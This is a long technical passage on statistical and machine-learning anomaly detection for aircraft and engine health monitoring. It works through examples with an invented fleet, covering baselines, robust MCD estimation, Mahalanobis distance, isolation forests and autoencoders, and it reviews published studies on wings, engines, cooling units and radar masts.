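A fleet baseline uses all the data, but differences between aircraft can hide a fault. Suppose healthy engines in the invented fleet average 4 mm/s of vibration in cruise. The averages for individual aircraft have a standard deviation of 0.8 mm/s, and each aircraft varies from flight to flight with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm/s. The standard deviation for the whole fleet is √(0.8² + 0.3²), or about 0.85 mm/s. The aircraft in the earlier example, whose vibration rose from 3 mm/s to 5 mm/s, would be only 1.2 standard deviations above the fleet average. Measured against its own history, it would be 6.7 standard deviations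 above its earlier average.

A baseline for each aircraft would catch this change, but it needs more data than most aircraft produce. To describe how 40 indicators vary together, engineers must estimate 40 averages, 40 variances and 780 covariances, or 860 numbers in all. An aircraft makes 250 flights a year, which is only about seven in each of the 36 groups. With 40 flights or fewer, some combination of the indicators will appear never to vary, and the slightest change in it will look infinitely abnormal.

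An aircraft's own baseline also treats any defect present from the start, such as the F-15's thin longeron, as normal.

Baldo also had some actuators with too little history for a reliable forecast from their own flights, so each forecast started from data pooled across all the actuators. To see how alike the aircraft were, Baldo compared the correlations between 50 flight parameters from one aircraft to the next. Most differed little, but for one pair of parameters the standard deviation across aircraft reached 0.31, which is not small on a scale from −1 to 1. The parameters also describe how the aircraft fly, so the comparison is weak evidence that the actuators are interchangeable.

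A practical mixture uses separate averages for each aircraft but the same variances and covariances for the whole fleet. Engineers subtract each aircraft's averages from its records, then pool the results from all 60 aircraft to estimate the variances and covariances. They have to estimate only the 40 averages from a single aircraft's records. This method assumes that all the aircraft vary in much the same way from flight to flight, which may no longer be true after one of them has a major repair.

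An aircraft with few flights can borrow from the fleet for its averages as well. A standard formula gives the aircraft's own average a weight of

w = n/(n + σ²/τ²),

and the fleet average a weight of 1 − w. Here n is the number of flights the aircraft has made, σ is the standard deviation from flight to flight, and τ is the standard deviation between aircraft. For the vibration level, σ is 0.3 and τ is 0.8, so a single flight already gives the aircraft's own figure a weight of 0.88. Oil temperature might vary by 6 °C from flight to flight but by only 2 °C between aircraft. In that case the aircraft's own average needs nine flights to reach a weight of one half and 81 to reach 0.9.

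Engineers still need to check the mixture for existing defects. Before accepting an aircraft's averages as normal, they can compare them with those of the other 59. An engine that averages 6.5 mm/s is about three standard deviations above the rest and should be inspected first. This comparison cannot reveal a defect that many aircraft share.

### Faults hidden in the reference data

Excluding known failures from the baseline still leaves in faults that nobody recorded, and these can hide later faults, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose a baseline consists of 100 vibration readings taken from one aircraft in cruise. Ninety come from when the engine was healthy and average 4 mm/s. The other ten come from a period when an unrecorded worn bearing raised the average to 7 mm/s. Each set has a standard deviation of 0.3, but together they have an average of 4.3 and a standard deviation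 of 0.95, about three times as large. If the same fault returns and vibration reaches 7 mm/s again, the reading will be 2.8 standard deviations above average, and an alarm set at three standard deviations will not sound. With a baseline of only the healthy readings, it would be ten standard deviations above average.

Dervilis demonstrated masking on a computer model of three masses joined by springs. The data contained 2,000 readings from the intact model and 200 from versions with one slightly weakened spring. When Dervilis calculated the average and covariances from all 2,200 readings, those from the weakened versions did not stand out, even when the spring was weakened by 3%.

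Robust estimation reduces the problem by basing the baseline on the records that agree best with one another. A common method is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which, according to *RobPy* (2024), a paper on a software package, dates from work by Rousseeuw in 1984. It searches for the most tightly packed subset of a given size. The determinant is a single number calculated from the covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances. For one indicator it is simply the variance. For several, it reflects the volume of the ellipsoid that surrounds the records. The search goes as follows:

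1. Choose h, the number of records in the subset. With n records and p indicators, h must be at least about (n + p + 1)/2, which for 15,000 flights and 40 indicators is 7,520.
2. Pick a starting subset at random and calculate its averages and covariances.
3. Measure how far every record in the full data set lies from those averages, relative to the spread of the subset in that direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance.
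4. Keep the h closest records, recalculate, and repeat until the determinant stops falling.
5. Do the same from many other starting subsets and keep the result with the smallest determinant.

Seven readings of one indicator illustrate the search: 3.7, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 7.0 and 7.2 mm/s, with h = 4. The search might start badly, with 3.7, 4.2, 7.0 and 7.2, which average 5.5 and have a variance of 2.5. The four readings closest to that average are 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 7.0, which average 4.8 and have a variance of 1.6. The four closest to 4.8 are 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, with a variance of about 0.01, and another round changes nothing. The final four exclude both high readings, even though the search started with them.

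Each round lowers the determinant or leaves it unchanged, but the search can still end at a poor subset. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) stresses that no single run guarantees the best answer, so the method needs many starts. To save time, the usual program runs only two rounds from each start and continues with the ten most promising subsets, as *Fast robust location and scatter estimation* (2023) describes. For large data sets, it also splits the records into parts, according to *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008).

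The tightest subset underestimates the normal spread because it leaves out healthy records at the edges. The program therefore multiplies the covariances by a correction factor, then recalculates the baseline from every record within a cut-off distance. *RobPy* gives the cut-off as √χ²(p, 0.975), which is about 7.7 for 40 indicators. If healthy records follow a normal distribution, about 2.5% of them still fall outside the cut-off, or some 375 flights a year in the invented fleet. These may well include a flight on the hottest afternoon of the year, so an engineer should check them and return the healthy ones to the baseline data.

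The choice of h is a compromise. *Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2019) explains that a subset of half the records can resist up to 50% contamination, while a subset of three quarters uses the data more efficiently but resists only up to 25%. For the whole fleet, 25% is ample, since only 50 flights in 15,000 are abnormal. It may be too little for one aircraft, because a fault that goes unnoticed for four months affects about 83 of that aircraft's 250 flights, or 33%. No setting helps if most of the records share a defect, because the method will then treat the defect as normal and reject the healthy records.

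MCD also assumes that the good records form one cluster. *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) starts from the condition that most observations come from a distribution with a single peak. If 60% of flights are navigation exercises and 40% are aerobatics, the method may keep the first group and reject the second as outliers. Engineers should therefore group flights by operating condition before applying MCD. Gradual wear is also hard to exclude because it leaves no gap between healthy and faulty records, so its early stages fall within the cut-off and stay in the baseline.

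In Dervilis's spring model, MCD exposed the hidden faults clearly when the spring was 3% weaker, but another robust method, which fits the smallest ellipsoid around the data, did better with smaller faults. The model was an easy test, because the readings were copies of a few simulated responses with random noise added. The Z24 bridge in Switzerland was a harder test. Engineers monitored it for a year before its demolition and deliberately damaged it towards the end of that year. Dervilis used 3,932 readings of four frequencies at which the bridge naturally vibrates, and the last 37% came after the damage began. The ordinary calculation did not reveal the damage, and MCD revealed it only about 1,000 readings after it started. MCD also flagged readings from a cold spell, when the frozen road surface stiffened the undamaged bridge, so someone still has to find out why the flagged records differ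 from the majority.

### Stating the operating envelope

Once engineers have chosen the reference data, they need to state the operating envelope, which is the set of conditions that the data cover. For the invented fleet, it would include air temperature, airfield height, take-off weight, engine power and type of flight. It should also list the sensors, engine mounts and bearings that the aircraft carried.

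The simplest envelope is a list of allowed ranges. Suppose the fleet flies from a coastal airfield all year and from a mountain airfield, 6,000 feet up, only in the cooler months. The list would allow airfield heights from 0 to 6,000 feet and temperatures from −10 to 38 °C. The flights behind it might be distributed like this:

| | Below 0 °C | 0 to 25 °C | Above 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal airfield | 400 | 7,900 | 4,200 |
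| Mountain airfield | 900 | 1,600 | 0 |

A take-off from the mountain airfield at 30 °C in July falls within both ranges, but the reference data contain no such flight. A healthy engine running hotter there could easily trigger an alarm. An airfield at 3,000 feet would also meet the listed conditions, though no aircraft in the data took off from that height.

Such gaps multiply with every condition added. If engineers divide each of five conditions into five bands, there are 3,125 combinations, and 15,000 flights could in principle cover them all. With ten conditions there are almost 10 million combinations, and the same flights could cover at most 0.15% of them, so most combinations inside the ranges must have no flights.

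A table of flight counts therefore describes the envelope better than a list of ranges, at least for the few conditions that affect the indicators most. Engineers can require a minimum number of flights in each cell. They can also require a minimum number of aircraft, because 900 flights by two aircraft are weaker evidence about the fleet than 900 flights by 30. An aircraft may still fly in conditions where the cell is empty, but the engineers should not rely on the detector's result until they have collected and checked data from flights in those conditions. A large number of flights in a cell does not guarantee a reliable result either, because a flight in familiar conditions can still produce an unfamiliar combination of indicators.

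## Measuring distance from normal data

Once engineers have reference data for an operating condition, they need a rule that turns a new flight's 40 health indicators into one abnormality score. The simplest rules use the indicators directly to measure how far the new flight is from the reference flights. Engineers can use these rules without examples of faults, but each rule depends on an assumption about what healthy data look like.

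Indicators have different units, so engineers usually standardise them first by subtracting each indicator's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised value of 2 then means two standard deviations above average for any indicator.

### A limit for each indicator

The oldest rule sets separate limits for each indicator, often three standard deviations either side of the average. If healthy readings follow a normal distribution, only 0.27% of them fall outside these limits. The engineer can also see at once which indicator triggered the alarm.

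False alarms add up when there are many indicators. If the fleet's 40 indicators were independent, the chance that at least one would exceed its limits on a healthy flight would be 1 − 0.9973⁴⁰, or about 10%. That would be roughly 1,500 false alarms a year. Widening the limits to 3.66 standard deviations reduces false alarms to 1% of healthy flights, but smaller faults then go unnoticed.

Separate limits also miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as vibration of 5 mm/s in an idling engine. Grouping flights by power setting solves that case, but engineers cannot group flights by every indicator.

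### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how indicators vary together. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the new flight's list of indicators, μ is the list of averages in the reference data and Σ is their covariance matrix. Engineers can take μ and Σ from the robust MCD search, so that unrecorded faults do not inflate them. For two standardised indicators z₁ and z₂ with correlation r, the formula becomes

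D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − r²).

Suppose exhaust temperature and fuel flow have a correlation of 0.9 in cruise, because an engine that burns more fuel runs hotter. On flight A, both are two standard deviations above average, which gives the point (2, 2). On flight B, exhaust temperature is two standard deviations above average and fuel flow is two below, which gives the point (2, −2).

- Flight A: D² = (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 4.2
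- Flight B: D² = (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80

If the healthy readings follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and only 0.1% of healthy flights exceed 13.8. Flight B is far over that limit because the difference between its two indicators is unusually large, although each value is ordinary on its own. On healthy flights, this difference has a standard deviation of only √(2 − 1.8), or 0.45. On flight B it is 4, which is 8.9 standard deviations, and 8.9² is about 80. A hot exhaust with little fuel burning suggests a faulty sensor or an engine problem.

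The choice of units does not affect the score, because any invertible linear transformation of the data leaves it unchanged, as Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* Engineers can record vibration in millimetres or inches per second, as long as they use one unit throughout.

With all 40 indicators, a healthy flight scores 40 on average and the 99.9% limit is 73.4. Flight B would score about 118 if its other 38 indicators were ordinary, so it would still raise an alarm. However, the score may miss a fault that affects only one indicator. If that indicator is five standard deviations from average and uncorrelated with the rest, the expected score is 25 + 39 = 64, which is under the limit. Separate limits on each indicator would catch this fault easily, so it makes sense to use both rules.

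Engineers sometimes compress the indicators first with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most and discards the others, but the discarded combinations can contain the evidence of an abnormality. In the two-indicator example, the main component is the sum of exhaust temperature and fuel flow. Flight B has a sum of zero, so it looks average, and all its abnormality is in the discarded difference. *Real-Time Damage Detection in an Airplane Wing During Wind Tunnel Testing* describes a test of this kind on a composite wing. The experimenters could weaken the bonding in one region of the wing by loosening fasteners. Hotelling's T², which measures distance within the main components, gave limited results. The Q measure, which is the size of what those components leave out, revealed the start of the damage and its extent.

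The chi-squared limit assumes that data from healthy flights follow a normal distribution. *Smartphone Application for Structural Health Monitoring of Bridges* describes an app that makes the same assumption about its own data and warns at the 5% level, which in the invented fleet would mean about 750 false alarms a year. The assumption fails if healthy flights form two separate clusters. The average then lies in the empty space between them, and a faulty flight with measurements near that average gets a low score.

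### Too many indicators and too few flights

The calculation so far treats μ and Σ as known. In practice engineers estimate them, and with 40 indicators the estimates have large errors unless they are based on many flights. The table shows the effect on new healthy flights if the indicators follow a normal distribution and the limit stays at 73.4.

| Flights in the reference data | Average score of a new healthy flight | New healthy flights over the limit |
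|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 99% |
| 100 | 69 | 36% |
| 250 | 48 | 3% |
| 15,000 | 40 | 0.1% |

Even with more flights than indicators, some combinations of indicators hardly vary in the sample, so an ordinary value on a new flight looks extreme. An engineer who tested the detector on its own reference data would miss this problem. With 50 reference flights, none of them can score above 48, so the test would produce no false alarms.

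Raising the limit reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss abnormal flights. With 50 flights, the limit would have to be nearly 1,500 to bring false alarms back to 0.1%. Flight B would score about 730 on average, so it would usually pass as healthy.

Shrinkage makes the estimate less extreme by mixing it with a simpler matrix:

Σ* = (1 − λ)Σ + λT.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. If T keeps the variances and sets every covariance to zero, shrinkage multiplies each correlation by 1 − λ. Suppose engineers have only seven cruise flights from one aircraft, and the true correlation between exhaust temperature and fuel flow is 0.9. About one in 20 samples of this size will give a correlation of 0.98 or more. A healthy flight that is half a standard deviation high on one indicator and half a standard deviation low on the other should score 5, but with an estimated correlation of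 0.98 it scores 25, which is a false alarm. Setting λ to 0.1 lowers the correlation to 0.88 and the score to 4.2.

Shrinkage also hides real faults. If the estimate of 0.9 was correct, shrinking it by 10% lowers flight B's score from 80 to 42, and shrinking it by half lowers the score to 14.5, barely over the limit.

Using fewer indicators helps more directly. Cutting them from 40 to ten, with the same 50 flights, reduces the share of healthy flights over the 99.9% limit from 99% to under 3%. *The application of machine learning to structural health monitoring* (Worden and Manson, 2007) warns that the need for data usually grows explosively with the number of measurements. But a fault that affects only the 30 discarded indicators can no longer be detected. Pooling the covariances of all 60 aircraft avoids that loss.

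### Tests on the wing of a Gnat

Several experiments have applied the Mahalanobis distance to the wing of a Gnat, a retired military trainer. The first part of one study, Worden, Manson and Allman (2003), used a simplified metal wingbox with a saw-cut in one of its stiffeners. In a later part, *Experimental Validation of a Structural Health Monitoring Methodology* (*Journal of Sound and Vibration*, pages 345–363), Manson, Worden and Allman (2003) turned to the Gnat, making several copies of an inspection panel and giving each a different controlled fault. All the faults were detectable, and one feature of the measurements separated every faulty panel from the sound ones. However, the researchers had faulty panels to test that feature on, and the operators of a fleet without recorded failures would have no such way of knowing which feature to watch.

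*Challenges for SHM from structural repairs* (Gardner, Bull and colleagues, 2022) describes another series of tests on the wing, in which experimenters imitated damage by removing whole panels. A shaker under the wing supplied random vibration, and three groups of accelerometers recorded the response. Each group had one reference sensor and three others. This gave nine paths from a reference sensor to another sensor, each crossing one panel. For each path, the experimenters divided the vibration at the other sensor by the vibration at the reference sensor, at 1,024 frequencies between 1,024 and 2,048 Hz. They took 100 measurements of each of 25 wing configurations.

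Bull, Worden and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Ensembles*, used half of their 700 measurements of the complete wing as reference data. They could not invert the covariance matrix because they had 1,024 frequencies and only 350 reference measurements. When they built models from 300 frequencies each, every new measurement of the complete wing scored as abnormal. They therefore built about 32 models, each from about 32 frequencies picked at random, and averaged the squared distances. This reduces the number of frequencies in each model without permanently discarding any.

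The limit was set by repeatedly generating random normal data of the same size as the reference data and recording the largest distance each time. The limit was the value that this distance exceeded in 1% of trials.

For seven of the nine panels, at least one path detected every measurement made with the panel off. The exceptions were the two smallest panels, 3 and 6. The best path for panel 3 missed 38.5% of the measurements made with that panel off, and the best path for panel 6 missed 4.5%. Detection depended heavily on sensor position. For example, the path across panel 1 missed 97.5% of measurements with panel 6 off. False-alarm rates were between 2.6% and 6.9% on eight paths and 15.7% on the path across panel 5.

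The results would look worse in service. An alarm that sounds when any of the nine paths exceeds its limit would have a false-alarm rate of at least 15.7%, and up to 50% if the paths gave false alarms on different measurements. A missing panel is also a much larger fault than a crack that has just started to form.

Refitting also changed the measurements of the complete wing, which fell into seven groups, one for each refitting, even though the experimenters controlled the torque on the screws. Dervilis's tests on the Tomahawk wing had a similar result. Bull and colleagues included all seven groups in the reference data, so their false-alarm rates don't show what would happen after an eighth refitting, such as a mechanic would do at the next inspection.

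### Nearest neighbours and kernel density

Nearest-neighbour methods can handle healthy data that form more than one cluster. The program measures the distance from the new flight to every reference flight and uses the average distance to the k closest as the score. If the fleet's navigation and aerobatic flights form separate clusters, a new flight needs to be near only one of them to get a low score. Comparing a new flight with 15,000 reference flights on 40 indicators takes 600,000 subtractions, which is trivial for a modern computer.

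Ordinary distance gives every indicator equal weight, so irrelevant ones can hide a fault. With 40 independent standardised indicators, two healthy flights are typically about 8.9 apart. A mismatch like flight B's in two of those indicators increases the distance to only about 9.3, well within the normal scatter. The Mahalanobis distance would detect the same mismatch easily, given enough flights to estimate the correlation.

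Distances are also harder to interpret when clusters differ in density. Navigation flights may resemble one another closely while aerobatic flights vary widely, so a distance that is normal for an aerobatic flight would be suspicious for a navigation flight. The local outlier factor (LOF) accounts for this by comparing the density of flights around the new one with the density around its neighbours.

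Kernel density estimation scores a new flight by the density of normal records around it. The program places a small bell-shaped curve over each reference flight and adds up the curves' heights at the new flight. The result depends heavily on the width of the curves. For example, suppose five healthy vibration readings are 3.7, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 mm/s, and a new reading is 5.0. With a width of 0.1, the estimated density at 5.0 is practically zero. With a width of 1, it is 60% of the density at 4.0, and the reading looks normal. With 40 indicators, even 15,000 flights are sparse, so narrow curves give most healthy new flights a density near zero.

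### Isolation forest and one-class support vector machine

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a flight from the others. The program takes a random sample of reference flights, often 256, picks an indicator at random and cuts the sample at a random value between that indicator's lowest and highest readings. It cuts each part again in the same way until every flight is alone or the resulting tree reaches a maximum depth, usually eight cuts. It builds many of these trees and averages the number of cuts needed to isolate the new flight.

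If a sample contains the five healthy readings above and one of 9.0 mm/s from a worn bearing, a first cut between 4.2 and 9.0 isolates the high reading. The first cut falls in that range 91% of the time (4.8/5.3). It can never isolate the reading of 4.0, which has other readings on both sides.

The method can handle many indicators and makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but each cut uses only one indicator. To isolate flight B, a tree has to cut on both exhaust temperature and fuel flow. With 40 indicators and eight cuts, only about 3% of paths involve both, so flight B may score much like a healthy flight. *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport* (2026) reports more generally that the method fails when anomalies take about as many cuts to isolate as normal records.

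The score also does not show which indicator was responsible. *Automatic Detection of Rare Observations During Production Tests Using Statistical Models* applies isolation forests to tests of new aircraft engines and uses Shapley values to divide the score among the measurements. There were no known answers to check the results against, so the paper also compares them with those of a separate clustering method, which were similar.

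A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the reference data. It measures the similarity of two flights with a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. It gives weights to some of the reference flights and flags a new flight if its weighted similarity to them is too low. The engineer chooses ν, an upper limit on the share of reference flights left outside the boundary. With ν = 0.01, at most 150 of the 15,000 reference flights are left outside. The engineer also chooses how quickly similarity falls with distance. If it falls too fast, the boundary fits the reference flights too tightly and the model flags healthy new flights. Without recorded faults, it is hard to know which setting is best.

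### Simple methods compared with deep ones

Two comparisons from late 2026 used the same 47 data sets from ADBench, a public collection of tables with known anomalies. Yi and colleagues used only normal records as reference data. Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, also tried reference data with unlabelled anomalies. The table gives average AUROC.

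| Method | Yi and colleagues, clean data | Bershtman and Cohen, clean data | Bershtman and Cohen, contaminated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | – | 0.851 | 0.739 |
| Kernel density | 0.842 | – | – |
| Local outlier factor | – | 0.829 | 0.654 |
| Isolation forest | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.764 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.796 | 0.756 | 0.701 |
| Deep SVDD (deep) | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.709 |
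| TCCM (deep) | 0.847 | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| FOCUS (pretrained) | – | 0.859 | 0.800 |

With clean reference data, plain nearest neighbours beat every deep method that Bershtman and Cohen trained separately on each data set. Their own method, FOCUS, adapts TabPFN, a network that its developers had already trained on large numbers of artificial tables. FOCUS had a slightly higher average score than nearest neighbours, but nearest neighbours had the best average rank across the data sets.

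Yi and colleagues got their best result, 0.864, by passing the records through a network with random, untrained weights and then calculating the Mahalanobis distance. Their best trained deep method scored 0.863. Neither study's main comparison included the plain Mahalanobis distance on the original columns.

The ranking of the methods changes when the reference data contains anomalies. Nearest neighbours and LOF lose the most performance, because an anomaly in the reference data gives similar new anomalies a close neighbour. Isolation forest loses little and becomes the best of the simple methods, though FOCUS leads it by 0.036, a statistically significant difference. In these tests, the contaminated reference data had the same share of anomalies as the table it came from. Only 0.3% of flights in the invented fleet are abnormal, so the loss there would probably be smaller, except for an aircraft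 that had flown for months with an unrecorded fault.

Scores vary widely between data sets, which the averages do not show. In *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026), an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal records, scored 0.731 on a bank's marketing data, while isolation forest scored 0.617. On the study's other data set, isolation forest scored 0.964 and beat Deep SVDD. Settings also matter, since the scores for TCCM and the one-class support vector machine each differ by about 0.04 between the two comparisons with clean data.

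Engineers with a table of 40 indicators therefore have little reason to start by training a deep network from scratch. Nearest neighbours or the Mahalanobis distance is a sensible first choice when they trust the reference data, and isolation forest is when they don't. But both comparisons score each row separately, so they don't test whether a method can find a fault that appears only as a slow drift over many flights.

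## Detecting faults from prediction and reconstruction errors

A distance score measures how far a flight lies from healthy reference flights. Other detectors train a model on the same reference flights to estimate what a new flight's readings should have been, then score the flight by the size of the model's error. The model can be a residual model, which predicts one sensor's reading from other measurements, or an autoencoder, which compresses the whole record and then rebuilds it.

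### Predicting one reading from others

To build a residual model, engineers pick a reading to predict, such as exhaust temperature, and the measurements that should determine it, such as altitude, airspeed, throttle setting and outside air temperature. They fit the model to healthy flights so that its average squared error is as small as possible. For each new flight, the program calculates the residual,

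r = x − M(w),

where w is the list of inputs, M(w) is the prediction and x is the actual reading. If the residual stays outside its healthy range for several flights, the program raises an alarm.

Suppose the model for the invented fleet predicts 610 °C for a certain cruise, and healthy residuals have a standard deviation of 5 °C. A reading of 635 °C is then five standard deviations above the prediction, even if the same engine reaches 680 °C on every take-off. The model replaces the 36 groups of operating conditions and learns from all 15,000 flights at once, a large advantage for a small fleet.

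The choice of inputs limits which faults the model can detect. A worn compressor makes an engine burn more fuel and run hotter. If the model uses fuel flow to predict exhaust temperature, the predicted temperature rises along with the measured one and the residual stays small. Altitude, airspeed, throttle setting and air temperature are safer inputs because wear does not change them.

A residual also responds most clearly to faults in the sensor it predicts. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) describes tests on an engine with sensors reading 20% too low. Faults in the predicted sensor were the easiest to detect, while results for other faults varied between models. Building a model for each important sensor and looking at the pattern of residuals therefore makes sense.

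### Compressing a record and rebuilding it

An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which turns a record z into a shorter list of numbers called the code, and a decoder D, which approximately reconstructs the record from the code. Engineers train both parts on healthy flights and use the squared reconstruction error, ‖z − D(E(z))‖², as the abnormality score. For 40 indicators, the code might have eight numbers. These are too few to copy every possible record, so the network relies on relationships that hold in healthy data. It reconstructs a record that breaks those relationships less accurately, which raises the record's score.

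The simplest autoencoder is linear and has a code of one number. For exhaust temperature and fuel flow, both standardised and with a correlation of 0.9, the best code is their average, c = (z₁ + z₂)/2, and the decoder returns (c, c). The table compares this autoencoder with a residual model that predicts exhaust temperature as 0.9 times fuel flow. When the engine is healthy, that model's residuals have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44.

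| Exhaust temperature, fuel flow | Rebuilt as | Squared error | Residual, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), healthy | (2, 2) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (2, −2), mismatch | (0, 0) | 8 | 8.7 |
| (6, 6), severe fault | (6, 6) | 0 | 1.4 |
| (8, 0), faulty temperature sensor | (4, 4) | 32 | 18.4 |

The mismatch is flight B from the previous section. Its error of 8 is 80 times the healthy average of 0.1, so both methods detect it easily. The severe fault raises both indicators together, which is how they vary in healthy engines. The autoencoder therefore rebuilds the record perfectly, and both it and this residual model miss the fault. The Mahalanobis distance would detect it, because the fault's D² of 38 exceeds the limit of 13.8.

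A nonlinear network might rebuild (6, 6) less accurately because its training data contained nothing similar, but this isn't guaranteed. Engineers should therefore monitor the code as well as the error. Here the code is 6, more than six standard deviations from its healthy average. A longer code makes the problem worse, because with two numbers the autoencoder could copy any record with zero error.

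In the last row, only the temperature sensor is wrong, but the autoencoder changes both readings by 4, so an engineer cannot tell which one is wrong. *Denoising autoencoder anomaly detection for correlated data* calls this effect spillover and proposes a denoising autoencoder as a more robust alternative. During training, engineers corrupt some of the inputs and teach the network to recover the original record. With many correlated sensors, the network can learn to use the other readings to correct a bad one.

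### How the two designs compare

*A Comparison of Residual-based Methods on Fault Detection* (Hsu, Frusque and Fink, 2023) tested both designs on 30 simulated jet engines. Ten developed a fault in the fan, ten in the high-pressure compressor and ten in the low-pressure turbine. The residual model predicted 14 sensor readings from four measures of the operating condition, while the autoencoder compressed all 18 values into eight. Both models learned from the first 16 flights of each engine, about three weeks of flying for an aircraft in the invented fleet. An alarm required three consecutive flights with an average error more than three standard deviations above the healthy mean.

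With the errors from all sensors combined into one score, the residual model raised the alarm an average of 24 flights after the fault began, and the autoencoder an average of 33. The residual model never raised the alarm for one engine, so its average excludes that engine. Setting separate limits for each sensor cut the delays to 15.5 and 17.3 flights respectively, but each model then gave a false alarm on one engine in 30.

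The two designs differed more clearly in diagnosis. With the prediction model, a compressor fault produced large residuals in the temperatures at the compressor outlet and after both turbines, while a turbine fault at first affected only the temperatures after the turbines. A mechanic could use these patterns to decide where to look. The autoencoder's errors spread over many sensors and varied from engine to engine. Neither design can distinguish a fault from a new operating condition, which can also cause large errors.

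An autoencoder is easier to set up when nobody knows which readings determine which, and it can detect a broken relationship among any of the sensors. A residual model is better when engineers have measured the operating condition well. Engineers can also combine the two by feeding residuals into an autoencoder. On simulated engines, *Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation* (2019) reports nearly 100% detection accuracy for networks given residuals from a physical model of the engine. Autoencoders given the raw readings did poorly, possibly because operating conditions varied so much.

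### Rolls-Royce's two-stage engine monitor

Rolls-Royce and the University of Sheffield have tried this combination on airline engines in service. *Cloud-Enabled Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection for Gas Turbine Faults* (Ameri, Montana and colleagues, 2026) uses steady-cruise records from 138 engines, collected over more than three years. In the first stage, a network predicts nine readings, mostly temperatures and pressures, from altitude, airspeed, air temperature and the speed of the low-pressure shaft. The engineers chose shaft speed over fuel flow as an input because the engine's control system holds shaft speed steady even when there is a fault. The average prediction error was below 1%.

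In the second stage, an autoencoder compresses the nine residuals. Its training includes a penalty for giving very different codes to flights made by the same engine at nearly the same time. The penalty has a weight of

λ = e^(−γΔt),

where Δt is the time between two flights and γ reflects the expected rate of wear. The weight is zero for flights by different engines or on either side of a repair. The abnormality score is the squared distance between a flight's code and the average code of the engine's previous k flights.

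An alarm counted as correct if verified maintenance records linked the flagged data point to a fault. The monitor's AUROC was 0.988, higher than that of the three methods it was compared with. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it detected 81.8% of the faulty points. These rates are close to those of the invented detector in the first section, but precision was only 1.5% because faults were much rarer than in that example. There were about 66 false alarms for every correct one, so engineers would need a further check before sending a mechanic to an aircraft.

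The paper gives the share of faulty data, under 0.1%, but not the number of separate faults. A detection rate of 81.8% could mean nine of 11 faults or 900 of 1,100, and the first would be much weaker evidence. The faults concerned fuel use and maintenance costs, not safety.

Comparing an engine with its own recent flights prevents normal wear from raising alarms, but it can hide a slow fault. Suppose engineers applied the same rule to vibration in the invented fleet, with k = 20, and a bearing raised the vibration by 0.01 mm/s per flight. Each reading would be only about 0.1 mm/s above the average of the previous 20, well within the usual scatter of 0.3 mm/s. After 250 flights, vibration would have risen by 2.5 mm/s without producing an unusual score. Engines in an old fleet also need to be compared with a fixed baseline, such as each engine's first flights after its last overhaul.

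### Airliner cooling units and radar masts

Basora, Bry and colleagues (2021), in *Aircraft Fleet Health Monitoring with Anomaly Detection Techniques*, studied the cooling units on a European airline's wide-body aircraft, for which the labels were less reliable. They trained three types of autoencoder on data from healthy flights and turned the reconstruction errors into a health indicator. Two types processed short stretches of a flight. The third was a recurrent network, which reads a series one step at a time and can process a whole flight.

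Basora and colleagues judged success by agreement with the maintenance logs. High scores tended to coincide with recorded failures, and in some cases the score rose for several flights beforehand. This is encouraging, but a correlation with the logs does not give a detection rate. One of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that the autoencoders rebuilt some faulty signals correctly, which would lead to missed faults, and rebuilt some healthy ones incorrectly, which would lead to false alarms.

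A later project shows how few usable failures such records may contain. *Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Cooling Units via Time-Frequency Health Indicators* (Llasag Rosero, Silva and Ribeiro, 2022) is based on data from 18,295 flights by 17 airliners over 29 months. The records listed 40 failures of cooling units, but the researchers could use only 21. Of the other 19, technicians had marked two as dubious and ten as only likely, and seven had missing or constant sensor data. After the researchers also excluded units with short histories, they had 11 cases for training and three for testing.

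Thales, which makes radars, had even fewer known failures. *Radar Health Monitoring Using Anomaly Detection* (Divanon, Lavigne and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team monitored the hydraulic masts that raise the antennas of four radars, named Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta. Sensors recorded oil temperature and the pressure in three actuators every ten seconds. The team trained an autoencoder on early data from Bravo, in sequences of 20 readings, and applied it to later data from Bravo and to the other three radars. They transformed the reconstruction errors to make their distribution closer to normal, then scored them using the Mahalanobis distance.

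In a first test on single sensors, the score jumped whenever a mast moved, though the maintenance team had reported no related faults. The researchers then kept only data from fully raised masts, which removed the false jumps but left the detector unable to find faults that appear during movement. They also dropped the third actuator because it behaved differently on different radars.

Only a few failures per radar were clearly linked to the mast. A rise in the score counted as a success if it matched a repair record or a built-in alert. On Delta, the score rose as the pressure in one actuator fell, and a defect report described abnormal pressure that could cause the mast to fail. On Charlie, a jump matched a faulty temperature sensor. Most of the jumps on Bravo matched a record, but at least one did not. Alpha showed nothing unusual.

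Delta is the most useful result because its decline was gradual, but a plain linear regression between two actuators had already shown that it differed from the other radars. One of Bravo's jumps could also have been found without an autoencoder, since the sensor reported an oil temperature above 60,000 °C. The study had too few clear failures to set an alarm threshold, so it provides no false-alarm or detection rate.

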